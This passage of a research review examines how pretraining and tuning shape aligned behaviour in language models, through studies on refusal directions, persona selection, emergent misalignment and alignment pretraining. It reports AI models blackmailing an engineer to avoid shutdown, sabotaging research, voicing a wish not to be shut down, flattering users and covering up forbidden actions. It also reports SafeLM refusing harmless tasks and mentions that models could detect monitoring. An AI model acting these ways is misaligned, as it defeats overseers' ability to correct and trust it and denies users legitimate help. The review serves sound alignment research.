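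Some of these refusals could be copies of a tuned model's output. Two of the models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, date from after the release of ChatGPT, whose refusals had spread across the web by then. Lawrence Chan pointed out in a comment that Gemma 2's developers had also filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data. LLaMA 1's web data ended before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia 12B, trained on an older corpus, refused 13%. When the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused all of them, but many of those refusals were only statements that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help. The counts therefore overstate how often these older models declined because a request was harmful.

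Kissane and colleagues also computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average internal activity on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Adding this direction to the base models' activity made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing it from Qwen and Gemma almost eliminated their refusals, so in those models tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had built. Removing it from LLaMA 1 did not have this effect, and the base model's short, blunt refusals were quite unlike the tuned version's long, moralizing ones, so tuning may have built more of the mechanism there.

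*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones was nearly the same before and after post-training, while the refusal direction changed more. A base model can therefore represent the difference between true and false, which is one ingredient of honesty. But it may still write a falsehood if the prompt looks like the start of a false text.

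The ability to recognize harmful requests also seems to come from pretraining. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) tuned models on responses without the instructions that prompted them. The models still followed a wide range of instructions, and rejected unsafe requests after learning when to refuse from the training responses.

Older evidence suggests that scale helps models represent uncertainty. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that larger models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched their accuracy well if the questions had the right format. But a model with accurate probabilities won't necessarily say "I'm not sure." People who don't know the answer to a forum question usually don't reply, so the corpus underrepresents admissions of ignorance, and tuning has to teach the model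 to put the uncertainty in its probabilities into words.

### Post-training as the selection of a persona

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain why pretraining might supply so much of aligned behavior. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They argue that predicting text requires predicting how the characters in it would act. For example, to continue a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a model has to predict what someone with his ambitions would do. They call the characters a model learns to simulate this way personas. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chat model behaves.

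On this account, every training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. The strictest version treats tuning as Bayesian updating:

$$P(c\mid x,y)\propto P(c)\,P(y\mid x,c),$$

where $c$ is a possible character, $x$ a prompt and $y$ the response in the training data. Suppose a conscientious character starts with a probability of one in 1,000, and each training response is twice as likely to come from that character as from the others. After ten examples its probability is about 51%, and after 20 it is 99.9%. The character's other habits come with it, including ones that no training example showed.

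If tuning works anything like this, the third premise is harder to defend. A developer could then produce a rare behavior without first sampling and rewarding it, as long as the corpus contains a character who would behave that way and the tuning data point to that character.

The best evidence comes from fine-tuning that generalizes unexpectedly. Models tuned to write insecure code also began expressing a wish to harm people, a result known as emergent misalignment. On the persona account, this happens because someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely to be malicious in general. The account also explains why the effect disappears when the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code. In GPT-4o, researchers found an internal feature that strongly controls this kind of misalignment and also activates on quotations from morally questionable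 characters in pretraining text.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and they describe several alternatives. On the "masked shoggoth" view, the network has alien goals and only plays the Assistant. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulator and only its characters have goals. A third possibility is that post-training builds a simple router that switches between personas. For example, a model trained to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics might switch from a character who knows about them to one whose knowledge stops in 2020. The user would be deceived even though neither character would be lying.

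Some results don't fit the simplest account, in which post-training only selects an Assistant character already learned in pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water. It continued the message with the outcome that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the outcome that led to the poisoning plan 1% of the time. Across many such messages, its base model was typically close to even. The tuned model was completing the user's words rather than the Assistant's, so tuning had changed more than the Assistant character. Other studies found internal features that exist only after post-training. These made up less than 1% of the features in one study, but they often concern refusals and responses to false information, which are among the behaviors that alignment training is meant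 to produce.

The account is also hard to refute. When a chat model says 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues attribute this to a network simulating a sensible character badly. That may be right, but a theory that can explain both humanlike and unhumanlike behavior predicts less than it seems to. They also expect the view that post-training mostly elicits existing abilities to become less accurate as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, which can create goal-directed behavior from scratch, as it has in chess and Go programs.

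### Changing the text about AI

A more direct test is to change the pretraining data, tune the resulting models in the same way and compare them. Korbak and colleagues (2023) did an early version of this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. In their best method, an automatic scorer rated the training text, and the model learned to predict each passage together with a "good" or "bad" label. To generate text, they supplied the "good" label. This reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten and worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by tuning on the same kind of feedback.

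In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the documents about AI in the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. For one model, they removed about 9% of the pretraining data, made up of documents that discuss AI and fiction about evil machines. For two others, they kept everything and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced a high-stakes choice and acted either well or badly.

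The models were tested on 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios and left out the other 1,503. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
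|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus AIs acting badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus AIs acting well | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% may mean only that it had no clear tendency. The documents about AIs acting well gave it one, and the effect carried over to scenarios the documents didn't cover. The documents about AIs acting badly had a much smaller effect.

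All the models then received the same supervised fine-tuning on about 2 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The comparison is a little unfair to tuning because its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, while the scenarios involved AIs deceiving or seeking power. The study also did not include reinforcement learning, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting.

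The models imitated nearly the same amount of text, which is the important point for the narrowing argument. About 1% of the text made the difference, and a developer can add that 1% late. When Tice and colleagues added only half a billion tokens of the good documents at the end of pretraining, the tuned model chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, compared with 13% when the documents were present throughout. Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

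Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that pretraining-style documents can change what a model learns from later alignment tuning. Between pretraining and alignment tuning, they trained models on synthetic documents about a specification of how the model should behave. Two models trained on documents about different specifications could end up with different values even when their alignment tuning was identical.

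### What filtering removes

Filtering made the models in this experiment safer, but adding good examples helped much more. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the good examples often show an AI considering and rejecting a harmful option, whereas the filtered model had seen very little about AIs in such situations. It may not have recognized what was wrong with the misaligned choice.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested this idea by training 1-billion-parameter models on corpora with different shares of toxic text. As the share rose from 0% to 20%, the untuned models' output became more toxic. But the models trained with 10% toxic text were easier to detoxify than those trained only on clean text. With weak steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text, they were less toxic than all the alternatives in the comparison and had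 the lowest cross-entropy loss. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO also worked better on them.

The proposed explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so a concept such as toxicity tends to share its direction with others if it rarely occurs in training. If the direction for insults has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the direction for informal speech, removing all activity along the first also removes 36% of the signal for the second, and the model becomes overly formal as well as polite. If more examples of insults reduce the similarity to 0.1, the same removal takes away only 1% of the signal for informal speech.

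A model can also learn to avoid harm without learning to recognize it well. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives two examples from SafeLM, an earlier model whose developers built safety into pretraining. SafeLM refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, which it called inappropriate, and to design a diaper advertisement because it involved children's products. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often SafeLM makes such refusals. The paper's own method adds regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Before any tuning, it reduced the success rate of one kind of attack on the base model from 9.9% to 2.9%, and a variant reduced it to 1.0%.

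Developers don't need to keep all pretraining data. A model can refuse to explain how to make anthrax without knowing how, so removing the recipe doesn't harm alignment. Tice and colleagues would also consider removing detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because these could help the model detect when it is being monitored. Filtering becomes a problem when it removes examples of bad conduct that the model needs to distinguish bad conduct from good.

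### Training that carried over to new situations

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated the cause in Claude 4. Most of its alignment training was on ordinary chats, while the tests had the model act on its own with software tools. They concluded that in situations the training didn't cover, the model behaved the way pretraining had taught it to expect an AI in a dramatic story to behave. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

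Researchers tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Tuning data | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI explaining its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of these, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
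| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The first set of examples showed exactly the right action in situations much like the test but hardly helped. Adding the reasons helped far more. The advice data looked least like the test, because the person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it, yet a small amount worked as well as 28 times as much data on AIs in dilemmas. The quality of the advice was essential. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

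Training on dilemmas like those in the test also improved results on broader audits less than training on the advice did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations than later models that had not trained on them.

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the model's expectations without showing it how to act in chats. They trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably, then gave it a small amount of general chat training. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, models trained on the documents kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning.

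### Missing behavior and behavior that isn't triggered

Pretraining doesn't seem to have removed the aligned behavior in these cases. Before any new training, Claude Sonnet 4 did the right thing in 78% of the attempts, so tuning had many good responses to reward. Changing a name in the scenario changed how often it misbehaved. The advice data could teach it not to blackmail only because it already had most of what it needed, including some understanding of why blackmail is wrong and the ability to connect advice for others with its own choices.

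Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

If training changes a behavior in only one context, the model can produce the behavior, but other contexts don't trigger it. A developer can check for this in a given context by changing the prompt, adding an internal direction (as in the refusal experiments) or tuning briefly on a few examples from other contexts. If any of these brings the behavior out, the model already had it. If they all fail, the model may lack something the behavior requires, and more demonstrations or documents are more likely to help than more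 reward. For safety, a behavior that never appears when it matters is little better than one the model lacks, but the two problems have different causes and remedies. Narrow tuning data can leave a behavior untriggered in other contexts at any scale of pretraining.

Scale could still contribute, because a larger model is better at telling contexts apart and so might more easily learn to behave well only in the kind of chat it was trained on. None of these experiments tests this.

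### Whether larger models are harder to align

Direct evidence on model size is thin, and much of it is old. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) had people try to get harmful output from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Among models tuned with RLHF, larger ones were harder to attack. There was no trend with size for plain language models or for models that were only prompted to behave well. In that experiment, larger models were better starting points for preference tuning.

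In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) found that larger models more often repeated a user's opinion back to them and more often expressed a wish to gain resources or preserve their goals. More RLHF made models express a stronger wish not to be shut down. These were answers to written questions from models now several generations old, but they include the clearest case in which both scale and tuning made a model less accepting of correction.

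In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise tuning methods to fix ten problems, such as deception and flattery, in one model. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This range is modest, and the result does not show that larger models needed less tuning. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale, although they saw improvements in every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onward. Tice and colleagues leave the same question open, but note that work on elasticity suggests the effects of pretraining are harder to override in larger models.

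### Behavior that people have not demonstrated

Imitation helps least with behaviors that developers want from an AI but that no person or fictional character has shown. Marks and colleagues give several examples: being comfortable with being turned off or modified, being unsure about one's own nature, coordinating with many copies of oneself, and doing without lasting memories. People generally don't want to die, and HAL 9000, the best-known fictional computer to face shutdown, kills to prevent it. More of the same writing would contain more characters who resist shutdown but still few who accept it.

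Accepting shutdown is rarer in pretraining data than the behaviors that make it up. For example, officials hand over power after losing an election, surgeons call in a colleague who knows more, and authors accept an editor's cuts to work they were proud of. If tuning can combine familiar skills, as it did in the experiments with invented tasks, it may be able to combine behaviors like these into acceptance of shutdown. Nobody has shown that it can, and a reward for it is hard to design because a model that only generates text agreeing to shutdown would earn the same reward as one that actually accepts it.

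Newer web text includes a lot of writing by and about AI assistants, so models trained on it have examples of an AI declining a request or admitting a mistake, which models from 2020 did not have. The newer text also contains more reports of AIs misbehaving. Developers can add what is still missing, and Anthropic describes Claude's constitution partly as an attempt to create a character that earlier writing lacked.

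A model may not take on a character even when its training data describes that character well. Kutasov and colleagues asked models trained on documents about the constitution what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. The answers still differed, even in Claude Opus 4.5.
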